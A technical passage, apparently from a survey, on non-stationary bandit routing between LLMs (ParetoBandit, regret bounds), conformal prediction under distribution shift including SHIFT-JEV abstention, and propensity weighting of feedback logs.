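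$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_k \mu_t^k \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{a_t}\right],$$

where $\mu_t^k$ is the expected reward of model $k$ on request $t$ and $a_t$ is the model the router picks.

How small this can be depends on how much the rewards move. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure the movement with a variation budget $V$, an upper limit on the sum of all changes:

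$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_k\left|\mu_{t+1}^k-\mu_t^k\right| \le V.$$

A's fall uses 0.3 of the budget, whether it happens overnight or over a month. Besbes and colleagues prove that for every method there is some pattern of rewards within the budget that causes dynamic regret of at least order

$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

and that a suitable method achieves this rate up to a factor logarithmic in $K$.

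The proof divides the requests into batches of length $B$. In each batch, one model drawn at random succeeds with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ and all the others with probability $1/2$. If $\varepsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt{B}$, the router can't reliably tell which model is better until the batch is nearly over, so it loses on the order of $\varepsilon B = \sqrt{B}$ in each batch. What it learns in one batch doesn't help in the next, so the loss over all $T/B$ batches is on the order of $T/\sqrt{B}$. The changes between batches use up about $\varepsilon T/B = T/B^{3/2}$ of the budget $V$, so the shortest batches the budget allows have length about $(T/V)^{2/3}$. With batches of this length, the total loss is on the order of $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

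For 100,000 requests and $V=1$, leaving out constants and $K$, this is about 2,150, compared with 316 for the $\sqrt{T}$ that is possible with fixed rewards. Halving the average loss per request takes eight times as many requests, compared with four times under fixed rewards.

When providers change their models at a steady rate, the budget $V$ grows in proportion to $T$. If $V = vT$, the batches have length $v^{-2/3}$, which doesn't depend on $T$. The router loses about $v^{1/3}$ per request for as long as it runs, because its information goes out of date as fast as it collects more. No method can avoid linear regret against every such pattern of changes.

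Linear regret can still be small, however. The worst case consists of many reversals, each too small to detect before the next. The example above, by contrast, has one large change every 21,000 requests, and the slower discount loses about 0.2 resolutions per 100 requests, a linear loss that many companies would accept.

### Restarts, windows, discounts and detectors

The simplest repair is to discard everything at regular intervals and start again. If the router restarts every $B$ requests, it pays a learning cost of order $\sqrt{B}$ in each of $T/B$ blocks. Changes within a block cost at most about $B$ times the movement in that block. The total is of order

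$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{B}} + BV,$$

and the best block length is again about $(T/V)^{2/3}$, which matches the lower bound. With 100,000 requests and $V=1$, this means a restart roughly every 2,150 requests. Someone has to know $V$ to choose the length, and every restart throws away good data if nothing has changed.

A sliding window drops old results one at a time. *Ballad* (2026) uses one to choose which LLM should propose the next change to a population of heuristics, which are rules for solving hard computational problems. The router picks the model with the highest

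$$\bar{U}^W(t) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log\min(t,W)}{n^W(t)}},$$

where $\bar U^W$ is the model's average over the last $W$ rounds and $n^W$ is the number of times the router used it in them. A model with no tries in the window gets an infinite score, so the router has to try it again. Here the system causes some of the drift itself, since a model that helps early on may run out of improvements once the population has moved on.

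Mendelson and Tadmor prove a limit for standard windows as well. Even with at most one change in the whole run, no choice of $W$ guarantees regret below

$$\tfrac{1}{20}\min\{T,\,(K\ln T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}\},$$

although another known method achieves about $\sqrt{T}$ in the same setting. A long window keeps outdated results, and a short one makes the router relearn the same small differences again and again. For two models and 100,000 requests, though, this lower bound is only about 300 lost resolutions. The result matters more to theorists, or to companies with enormous traffic, than to a small company choosing a window.

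A more immediate problem is that theoretical exploration bonuses are too large for short windows. Under the bound derived above, telling a model that scores 0.9 from one that scores 0.8 can take up to about 5,500 tries of the worse model, but the window holds only 1,000 requests. Designers therefore use much smaller bonuses, and their routers work better than the proofs guarantee.

Discounting removes old results gradually. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, note that practitioners often prefer it because many environments drift gradually. The best discount depends on the amount of drift, which nobody knows before launch. The earlier version of this work, *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits* (2023), sets $1-\gamma$ proportional to the square root of the drift per request, so the memory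 should be half as long when there is four times as much drift.

A second bandit can choose the window length, a method that *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) calls "bandit over bandit". The second bandit tries different window lengths on successive blocks of requests and learns which ones yield more reward. In the paper's simulations with growing drift, this method had much lower regret than a sliding window alone. However, the second bandit also has to learn, which in theory adds a term of order $T^{3/4}$ to the regret bound.

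Change detection keeps all the data until a statistical test signals a change. This suits rare, abrupt changes, because the router loses little while nothing changes. But the test must be sensitive. With the interval width derived above, a router that waited until A's intervals from before and after the fall no longer overlapped would need about 1,050 requests, twice as many as the plain average. More sensitive tests exist, but none can detect a change in a model that the router never tries, so the router must also keep exploring.

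Wei and Luo combined detection with restarts in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021). Their method, MASTER, needs no advance knowledge of $V$. It runs many copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm on a random schedule, so that fresh copies keep exploring while older ones use what they have learned. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) explains that whenever drift is weak, the base algorithm must keep its regret low and give an optimistic estimate of the best available reward. MASTER can't directly observe when drift has become too strong, so after every step it runs two tests for signs that these properties have failed, and restarts if either test detects a failure. This achieves near-optimal rates without tuning, but the tests have to allow for ordinary noise, so a small change can reduce the company's reward for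 a long time before either test detects it.

### When rewards depend on the prompt

Most of the results so far concern models with one success rate each. A router that reads prompts needs results for drifting linear rewards, where $\theta_t$ changes over time and its path length $P = \sum_t \|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|$ replaces $V$. The lower bound has the same form, $P^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, but for years the known methods reached it only under restrictive conditions.

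In the linear formulation, an option is a list of numbers describing both the prompt and a model, so the options change with every request. The best model can therefore differ from one request to the next even if $\theta$ stays fixed. This is a difficulty because many proofs assume that the options stay the same, so that one choice can remain best for a whole block.

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, get round this by comparing the router within each block with a fixed model of rewards, the $\theta$ from the start of the block. Later in the block this model is slightly wrong, by at most an amount proportional to the drift $P_I$ within it. Statisticians call this misspecification, and some existing bandit algorithms already tolerated it. On $n$ requests with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, such an algorithm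 has regret of order $\sqrt{n}+n\varepsilon$. Restarting it on each block gives the same sum as before, with $P$ in place of $V$, and hence regret of order $P^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The algorithm needs the total $P$ to set the block length, but not the drift in each block, because it runs several copies designed for different sizes of error and learns which one to use.

The table gives the rates and conditions that Hu and colleagues report, leaving out logarithmic factors and the number of features.

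| Method | Is $P$ known? | Rate | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted or discounted upper confidence bounds | Yes | $P^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | Options may change with each request |
| Sliding window | Yes | $P^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | Every option points along one of a set of perpendicular directions |
| Sliding window with bandit over bandit | No | $P^{1/3}T^{2/3}+T^{3/4}$ | Same as for the sliding window |
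| Restarted adversarial method | Yes | $P^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | Options never change |
| Wei and Luo's method | No | Near-optimal | Options never change |
| Hu and colleagues' first method | Yes | $\sqrt{T}+P^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | Options may depend on past choices, but the drift may not |
| Hu and colleagues' second method | Yes | $\sqrt{T}+P^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | Finite number of models; prompts and drift are both fixed in advance |

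With $P=1$ and 100,000 requests, improving the rate from $T^{3/4}$ to $T^{2/3}$ lowers it from about 5,600 to about 2,150, before constants. The conditions behind each result matter at least as much. Wei and Luo's analysis of linear rewards does not cover a router whose options change with each prompt. Hu and colleagues' first method covers this case, even when past spending determines which models are eligible, but it requires drift that does not depend on the router's choices. That assumption is reasonable when a provider silently updates a model, but not when customers rate answers more harshly because the router sent them to a poor model last week.

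### ParetoBandit

The previous section drew on Taberner-Miller for prices. The same paper, from April 2026, describes ParetoBandit, an open-source router that combines discounting with control of spending. It turns each prompt into 26 numbers and keeps two running totals for each model $a$: a matrix $A_a$, which records what kinds of prompt the model has received, and a vector $b_a$, which records how well it did on them. The estimated weights are $\hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1}b_a$. After a reward $r_t$ arrives, the update is

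$$A_a \leftarrow \gamma^{s}A_a + x_tx_t^\top,\qquad b_a\leftarrow\gamma^{s}b_a+r_tx_t,$$

where $s$ is the number of requests since the model's last update and $\gamma=0.997$. A result loses half its weight after about 231 requests. The router picks the eligible model with the highest

$$x_t^\top\hat\theta_a+0.01\sqrt{v_a}-p_a(\lambda_t+\lambda_c).$$

The first term is the predicted quality. The second is an exploration bonus in which $v_a$ measures uncertainty and grows while the model goes unused. In the third, $p_a$ is the model's price on a logarithmic scale and $\lambda_c$ is a fixed penalty.

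The budget multiplier $\lambda_t$ adjusts the penalty to actual spending. With $\bar c_t$ for a running average of recent costs and $C$ for the operator's ceiling on the average cost per request,

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+0.05\left(\frac{\bar c_t}{C}-1\right),$$

kept between 0 and 5. If spending runs at twice the ceiling, the multiplier rises by 0.05 with each request. Whenever it is positive, the router also excludes every model whose price exceeds the highest price in the set divided by $1+\lambda_t$. By this formula, any overspending that lifts the multiplier above zero immediately rules out the most expensive model.

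The ceiling applies to the average request, so a surge in traffic can still push spending over a monthly budget. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) study a fixed total budget instead in *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*. Service ends when a call exhausts the budget, so one unexpectedly long answer can leave every later task unserved. Their router therefore penalises calls based on a cautious estimate of their cost rather than the average.

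Taberner-Miller tested ParetoBandit on 1,824 prompts from nine public benchmarks, using stored answers from three models. A fourth model, DeepSeek-R1, had graded all the answers, giving average scores of 0.793 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Mistral-Large and 0.932 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Each drift test had three phases of 608 prompts: normal conditions, a sudden change, and a return to normal.

In the price test, Gemini became almost free in the second phase. The table shows average spending in each of the three phases, in order, as a multiple of the ceiling.

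| Router | Tight budget | Moderate budget | Loose budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting, no multiplier | 1.07, 0.89, 1.09 | 0.57, 0.40, 0.61 | 3.07, 0.14, 3.26 |
| The same, told of each price change | 1.07, 0.99, 1.44 | 0.57, 0.44, 2.14 | 3.07, 0.17, 0.94 |
| Forgetting, no multiplier | 2.62, 0.88, 5.50 | 1.50, 0.43, 4.13 | 3.08, 0.17, 4.93 |
| ParetoBandit | 1.01, 0.95, 1.04 | 0.99, 0.65, 1.00 | 0.96, 0.23, 0.95 |

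ParetoBandit's spending never exceeded the ceiling by more than about 4%. It also took advantage of the cheap period, raising average quality by 0.071 under the tight budget. Forgetting alone made spending worse, which the multiplier corrected. As old results fade, the router becomes less certain about each model, and the exploration bonus then steers it towards expensive ones.

The quality test was harder for the router. In the second phase, Mistral's average score fell to 0.75 while its price stayed the same. Under the moderate budget, its share of requests fell from 71% to 50%, then rose only to 54% after its quality recovered. Average quality in the last phase was 97.5% of its original level. The router's response to the drop looks incomplete, since the degraded Mistral scored lower on average than Llama and cost about 18 times as much. However, some of the requests Mistral received in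 the second phase presumably came at the start, before the router had adjusted, and Mistral may still have been the better model for some prompts.

The weak return to Mistral is easier to explain. A router that uses a model less also collects less evidence of its recovery, and the price penalty can outweigh the exploration bonus. ParetoBandit recovered from larger falls in quality when it had more time. After 608 normal prompts, it regained at least 97% of its original quality only if the fall had been no larger than about 17%. After 1,216 prompts, it did so for falls of up to about 30%.

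Forgetting seemed to reduce performance very little. When Taberner-Miller tuned the router only for stable conditions, the best setting was no forgetting, but a setting of 0.997 lowered the performance measure by just 0.08%. The loss would probably be larger for a customer-service assistant, because the graded scores were fixed numbers, whereas customers' ratings are noisy and often missing, and noise makes forgetting more harmful. The tuning also used a simulated failure of Mistral, with a memory chosen to suit the length of the test phase, so the quality test resembled what the router had been tuned for. In separate checks, though, similar settings worked almost as well, and the router also coped with failures of the other two models.

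Old data can also enter through the starting estimates, which ParetoBandit normally takes from earlier prompts. When Taberner-Miller swapped the scores of the cheapest and the best model in those prompts and gave the estimates the weight of 1,000 observations, median regret was 37% higher than with no starting estimates. With the weight of ten observations, the swap did no harm on balance. A company that starts a router from last year's evaluation should give that evaluation little weight if the ranking of the models may have changed since.

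None of the regret bounds above applies to ParetoBandit. Taberner-Miller says that the formal $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee of the budgeted bandit methods it builds on is voided by its modifications: the ceiling on average cost, the smoothing of costs, the exclusion of expensive models and the logarithmic prices. A related theory allows smoothing but assumes i.i.d. contexts, an assumption that drift violates. The evidence that the router keeps to its budget is therefore experimental. Taberner-Miller injected all the drift in these tests into stored data, so the router's choice of model could not lead customers to rephrase a question, give up on the assistant or rate it differently.

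## Keeping an error rate at its target when data shift

The model a router picks may still answer wrongly, so an assistant that can abstain needs a rule for deciding which answers to give. Split conformal prediction, the conformal method outlined at the start, provides one. It splits the data into one part that trains the model and a separate calibration set that fixes the threshold.

### From scores to a decision

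Take a multiple-choice question with four options. The model gives each option a probability, and a common score is one minus that probability. Engineers sort the correct options' scores from $n$ calibration questions and use the one in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the earlier example, this was the 900th smallest of 999 scores. Suppose it is 0.7. The prediction set for a new question then contains every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If the four probabilities are 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the set has one option and the assistant answers. If they are 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05, the set has two options and the assistant hands the question to staff.

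The set misses the correct option only if that option's score ranks above position $k$ among all $n+1$ scores, old and new. Under exchangeability every rank is equally likely, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{miss}) \le 1-\frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The bound can fail completely when the ranks are not equally likely. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every calibration score is 0 and every new score is 1. The cut-off is then 0, so coverage is zero whatever the target.

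When old and new data resemble each other, the method works well. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) used it to set upper limits on the number of tokens a model call would use. The paper calibrated the limits on half of a collection of real ChatGPT conversations and tested them on the other half. Usage stayed within the limit 95.2% of the time, against a target of 95%. A limit that assumed normally distributed errors held 92% of the time.

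Even then, the guarantee covers the sets, not the answers that customers receive. If 60% of questions get a one-option set and all the misses fall among them, 17% of the assistant's answers are wrong even though coverage is 90%. Controlling the error rate among those answers, called selective risk, takes a different procedure. SHIFT-JEV, described below, uses one.

### A threshold from easier questions

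Suppose the engineers calibrated on easy questions and set the cut-off at 0.3, because the correct option had a probability of at least 0.3 in 90% of cases. On the harder questions that arrive after launch, the correct option reaches 0.3 in only 60% of cases, so coverage on those questions is 60%. If they make up a third of traffic, overall coverage is 80%. Calibrating on more easy questions would not restore the 90%, because it would only give a more precise estimate of a cut-off that is wrong for the new mix of questions.

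*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) measured this effect on real outputs. GPT-2, a small early language model, continued 4,000 prompts, and a classifier scored each continuation for toxicity. The goal was to set a threshold that only 10% of scores would exceed. That threshold was 0.004 for the mildest quarter of the prompts and 0.583 for the most toxic quarter. When prompts arrived one quarter at a time, 13.3% of scores exceeded a threshold fixed at the start. The rate was 14.4% in the first 150 prompts after each change.

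A large shift can also leave coverage intact if it barely changes the scores near the threshold. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a median score of 0.10 in one broad group of subjects and 0.55 in another. Yet the 90th percentile stayed between 0.96 and 0.98, so a fixed threshold still met its target. However, this threshold was of little practical use, because at such a high level of risk the system would have withheld at least 99.9% of its answers.

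### The same questions under different settings

Scores depend on how a company runs the model as well as on what people ask. In an October 2026 audit, Doula and Mühlhäuser varied quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, and temperature, which makes the model's probabilities sharper or flatter. They combined three levels of precision with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0, giving 12 configurations, and tested eight models of roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets.

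The table shows average coverage across the eight models when the deployed model used the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5. The target was 90%.

| Dataset | Calibrated on the same settings | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting encyclopedia entries) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
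| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The questions, the correct answers and the trained models were the same throughout. A change in temperature alone can cause a miss. For example, if two one-token options have probabilities 0.65 and 0.35 at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature squares the odds between them and gives 0.78 and 0.22. With the cut-off from the earlier example, the set includes the second option at a temperature of 1 but not at 0.5, so at 0.5 it misses the correct answer if that option is correct.

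The direction and size of the effect differ between models. On DBpedia-14, calibrating on other settings raised average coverage to 94.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and lowered it to 79.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model. A company therefore can't use the same safety margin for every model.

The audit's relevance depends on who controls the settings. A company that runs its own model can recalibrate whenever it changes them, but one that rents a model often cannot tell when the precision has changed, because most hosts do not disclose it. The averages above combine settings that differ in temperature with settings that differ only in precision, so they do not show the effect of a change in precision alone.

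A simple repair is to calibrate separately for every configuration and use the most lenient cut-off. The resulting set contains the set each configuration would have needed, so coverage holds for all of them. On MMLU-Pro, this restored average coverage to 92%, with 7.5 options per set compared with 7.1 when calibrating on the right settings. The sets grew only slightly because the deployed setting already needed nearly the most lenient cut-off. But MMLU-Pro questions have only nine or ten options, so a set of seven is of very little use to a customer. The repair also fails for any configuration that was not included in the calibration.

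### Reweighting old questions

When the mix of questions changes, engineers can give more weight to the old questions that resemble the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration question by the likelihood ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

which says how much more common questions like $x$ have become. The cut-off is then a weighted percentile of the old scores. As a precaution, the calculation treats the new question's unknown score as infinitely high, with that question's own weight.

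Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration questions are easy and 100 are hard, but half of new questions are hard. Each easy question gets a weight of 0.56 and each hard one a weight of 5, so the 100 hard questions carry half the total weight. By a standard measure, the 1,000 weighted questions hold about as much information as 360 unweighted ones.

Weighting does not help with concept shift, such as a change in the refund period. It also requires the ratio, which engineers usually have to estimate from text.

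Developers do not have to estimate the shift when their own software chose the new inputs. Suppose a program picks which customer questions staff should label next, favouring those that are difficult for the current model. The new inputs then depend on the old data, which is a self-induced covariate shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (Fannjiang et al., 2022) adapts conformal prediction to one step of this kind of process, in which a model trained on known molecules helps to propose a new one.

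*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains why this is possible. A conformal method needs only the relative probability of each ordering of the data. Under exchangeability all orderings are equally likely, and under ordinary covariate shift their probabilities depend on which question comes last. When software selects the inputs, the probabilities depend on the selection rule, which the software's developers know. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster et al., 2024) extends the idea to many rounds of selection, over which shifts can accumulate. An exact calculation generally requires summing over every ordering, and 20 data points have more than $10^{18}$ orderings, so long histories require approximations.

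These methods cover only the part of a feedback loop that the developers control, because nobody knows the probabilities behind customers' own decisions, such as whether to call instead.

Imperfect weights leave a penalty. Opoku and Banahene show that if scores are independent given the prompts, and the weights depend only on the prompts, a weighted threshold with a fixed target satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{miss}) \le \alpha + 2\sum_s p_s\, d_s,$$

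where $p_s$ is the normalised weight on old question $s$. The distance $d_s$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new score distributions give to any event. If 20% of the weight sits on questions with a distance of 0.25 and the rest match perfectly, a 10% target becomes a guarantee of at most 20%. The distances are unknown in practice, so a company can't compute its own guarantee.

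Another option is to set thresholds so that coverage holds within each chosen group. If coverage is 90% for billing questions and 90% for lost-parcel questions, overall coverage stays at 90% however the mix of the two changes. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, extend this argument to a whole class of changes in the mix, without estimating any ratio. Their method still assumes that correct answers do not change.

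### Correcting the threshold after every answer

A company could also recalibrate whenever an alarm signals a change, as Xie suggests. Adaptive conformal inference makes a small correction after every question instead. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed $\alpha$ in the cut-off with a working level $a_t$ and update it by

$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\eta(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

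where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it did not. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=0.02$, a miss lowers $a_t$ by 0.018, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.002.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If $a_t$ falls below 0, the next set contains every option, so it can't miss and $a_t$ rises. If $a_t$ exceeds 1, the next set is empty, so it must miss and $a_t$ falls. Each step is smaller than $\eta$, so $a_t$ always stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. Adding up the updates over $T$ rounds gives

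$$a_{T+1}-a_1=\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

and therefore

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|=\frac{|a_1-a_{T+1}|}{\eta T}\le\frac{\max(a_1,1-a_1)+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

With $a_1=0.1$ and 1,000 rounds, the right-hand side is $0.92/20=0.046$, so the average error is within 4.6 percentage points of the 10% target. It can be that far below the target, but at most 0.6 points above it, because $a_t$ starts at 0.1 and cannot fall below $-0.02$. The full range is therefore 5.4% to 10.6%.

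Gibbs and Candès tested the method on predicting volatility from daily stock prices. Over two-year windows, its error rate stayed within the range expected if each prediction had an independent 10% chance of being wrong. With a fixed level, the error rate was far from the target for some stocks, including that of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

The update requires knowing after each question whether the set contained the correct answer. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings provide less information than this. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* and *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) address this limitation for different kinds of partial feedback.

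### What a correct average can hide

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar et al., 2023) describes a rule that ignores the data. It outputs every possible answer in 90% of rounds and the smallest possible set, which can be empty, in the rest. If those smallest sets are empty, the rule misses exactly 100 times in 1,000 rounds. It therefore easily meets the bound above, even though its sets provide no information about any particular question.

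Increasing the step size $\eta$ to tighten the adaptive method's bound moves the method towards this rule. The bound has $\eta$ in its denominator, so larger steps make it tighter, and $\eta=1$ would bring the average within 0.2 points of the target after 1,000 rounds. But each miss would then lower $a_t$ by 0.9, almost always to below zero, and the next several sets would contain every option.

At ordinary step sizes, errors can still cluster. Suppose questions keep getting easier and the assistant has 450 hits in a row. With $\eta=0.02$, $a_t$ climbs from 0.1 to 1, and the sets shrink to almost nothing. If hard questions then arrive, the sets can miss 56 times in a row before $a_t$ falls below zero. In this worst case, which a long-run guarantee allows, the average error is 11% over all 506 questions but 100% for the last 56 customers.

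Bhatnagar and colleagues propose low regret as an additional test. They use the pinball loss, which for a 10% target is 0.9 times the distance between the cut-off and the correct answer's score when the cut-off is too low, and 0.1 times that distance when it is too high. If every correct answer scores 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 has zero loss. The rule that ignores the data alternates between 1 and 0 and has an average loss of 0.09 per round, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

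Several later methods aim for good coverage over short periods. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), introduced DtACI, which runs many step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to those that have worked well. The new bounds drop three assumptions behind their earlier results on short periods: a known amount of shift, a particular model of how the data arise, and a prediction model that is never retrained.

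Other methods require coverage both within groups of questions and among all questions that receive the same threshold. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes that the second requirement rules out mixing full and empty sets, since the full sets would have 100% coverage and the empty ones none. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the two requirements together multivalid coverage. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) seeks multivalid coverage when an adversary may choose the data, and points out that coverage on $n$ questions can't be expected to come closer to the target than about $1/\sqrt n$. In a group of 100 questions, chance alone typically moves 90% coverage by three points, so a company with many small groups can guarantee little about each one.

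Keeping prediction sets small can also lead to more errors. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, studies prediction intervals for numbers. If the data arrive in random order, an algorithm can reach nearly the target coverage with intervals no longer than the best fixed interval in hindsight. For arbitrary sequences, any algorithm that keeps its intervals close to that length must sometimes make several times as many errors as the target allows. No single algorithm is optimal in both settings, so one that is optimal for arbitrary sequences does worse than it could on randomly ordered data. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines how much sets grow when a limit on misses must hold throughout a run and not only at its end.

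Opoku and Banahene compared some of these ideas. Their method combines similarity weights, a preference for recent prompts when the current one looks unfamiliar, and the adaptive update. On the toxicity task, its error rate just after a shift was 9.5%, compared with 11.2% without the update and 14.4% for a fixed threshold. On simulated data, removing the update raised the rate from 9.0% to 21.4%, while changing the weighting moved it by less than a percentage point. DtACI did as well as their method or better in most settings. Opoku and Banahene had expected the weights to help more, which makes the result more credible. The update is therefore the first thing to try for a company that can check its answers. In these tests, though, the correct score arrived after every prompt, which rarely happens in customer service.

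### SHIFT-JEV: certified abstention with controlled adaptation

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) combines abstention with cautious retraining. The system handles tasks in which a model chooses from a list of options, such as identifying what a customer wants. A small statistical model estimates the risk of error from the probability of the top option, its lead over the runner-up, the number of options and similar signals. The system answers only if the estimated risk is below a threshold.

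Engineers choose the threshold with a procedure called Learn-then-Test. They fit the risk score on one half of the calibration data and test candidate thresholds on the other half, from the strictest to the most lenient. For each threshold, they compute a 90% upper confidence bound on the error rate among answered questions. They stop at the first threshold whose bound exceeds the target and use the last one that passed. If new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, selective risk is at or below the target with at least 90% probability.

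Saeed and colleagues also measured how unfamiliar each input was. For inputs unlike any known type of data, their method uses the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on the original tasks and the other certified on two different tasks that stand in for shifted data.

The experiments used two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and nine shifted sets of questions. The shifts included 77 kinds of banking request, financial tweets, changes in how often each option was the correct answer, and requests that fitted none of the options. Three training runs per model gave 27 tests, each with a target of at most 10% of answers being wrong.

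| Model | Rule | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Tests over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Conformal set with one option | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 |
| 0.6B | Certified threshold on top probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 |
| 0.6B | Certified threshold on learned uncertainty | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 |
| 0.6B | SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 |
| 4B | Conformal set with one option | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |
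| 4B | Certified threshold on top probability | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| 4B | Certified threshold on learned uncertainty | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| 4B | SHIFT-JEV | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |

Most of the improvement came from the learned uncertainty score. The simpler rule with that score did about as well as the full system, and choosing thresholds by familiarity changed little. Applying the stricter threshold to every input gave only three violations for one model and two for the other, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule after seeing the results. No threshold could have helped on some inputs. Even among the 5% of banking requests and financial tweets on which the smaller model was most confident, it was wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

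SHIFT-JEV never exceeded a 5% target error rate on shifted questions because it answered almost none of them. In five of six runs, it also refused every question from the original tasks. A threshold could pass only if the observed error rate was below about 2–3%, because there were only 60 to 350 answered calibration questions.

Once staff have labelled a batch of new questions, the system can retrain, mixing in old examples and penalising large departures from the previous model's behaviour. It keeps the update only if accuracy on 80 held-out new questions improves significantly and accuracy on old tasks falls by no more than five points. On the smaller model, final average accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for five standard methods. Most of the gain came from the old examples and the penalties. The acceptance test added only about one point, but it rejected every update in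 a control stage where nothing had changed.

On the larger model, the acceptance test was too strict. It rejected gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points on financial tweets because 80 questions were too few to confirm them, and the system ended up 0.4 to 1.4 points below the standard methods.

The statistical guarantee applies separately to each known type of data and requires fresh labels whenever a new type appears. It does not cover unseen shifts. Small calibration sets make results uncertain even for known types. In one training run, Saeed and colleagues recertified the smaller model's thresholds after it adapted, using 160 questions per type. The model then answered 44.5% of requests that might fit none of the options, with an error rate of 4.5%, but its error rate on its original tasks was 11.6%, above the target.

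## Learning from partial, delayed and unreliable feedback

SHIFT-JEV's engineers could check each threshold against correct answers. A deployed assistant mostly has customers' ratings, which cover only the answers it gave and the models it chose.

Seeing only these outcomes can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose model A resolves 75% of requests and model B resolves 80%, and a router tries each once and then always picks the one with the better average. There is a 15% chance that A succeeds and B fails on those first tries. B's average is then 0 and A's always stays above 0, so the router never tries B again and resolves, on average, five fewer requests per 100 than it would with B.

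Averages can mislead even when the router keeps using both models. Suppose a log contains 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard requests, and the router sent 90% of the easy ones to model A and 90% of the hard ones to model B.

| Requests | Sent to A | A resolved | Sent to B | B resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 765 (85%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Hard | 100 | 50 (50%) | 900 | 540 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 815 (81.5%) | 1,000 | 630 (63%) |

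B is better at both kinds of request, yet its overall average is 18.5 points lower because it received most of the hard ones.

### Weighting each outcome by its propensity

The usual correction relies on the propensity, the probability with which the system chose the action it took. B received one easy request in ten, so each of its outcomes on easy requests has to stand for ten requests and gets a weight of 10. In general, if $p_t$ is the probability that the router picks B for request $t$, the estimate of B's success rate over all $n$ requests is

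$$\hat V_B=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbb{1}\{I_t=B\}}{p_t}\,r_t .$$

This is inverse-propensity weighting. Let $r_{B,t}$ be the reward B would earn on request $t$. The request contributes $r_{B,t}/p_t$ with probability $p_t$ and 0 otherwise, so its expected contribution is $r_{B,t}$. In the table, B's 90 easy successes count as 900 and its 540 hard ones as 600, which gives 1,500 out of 2,000, or 75%. The same calculation gives 67.5% for A.

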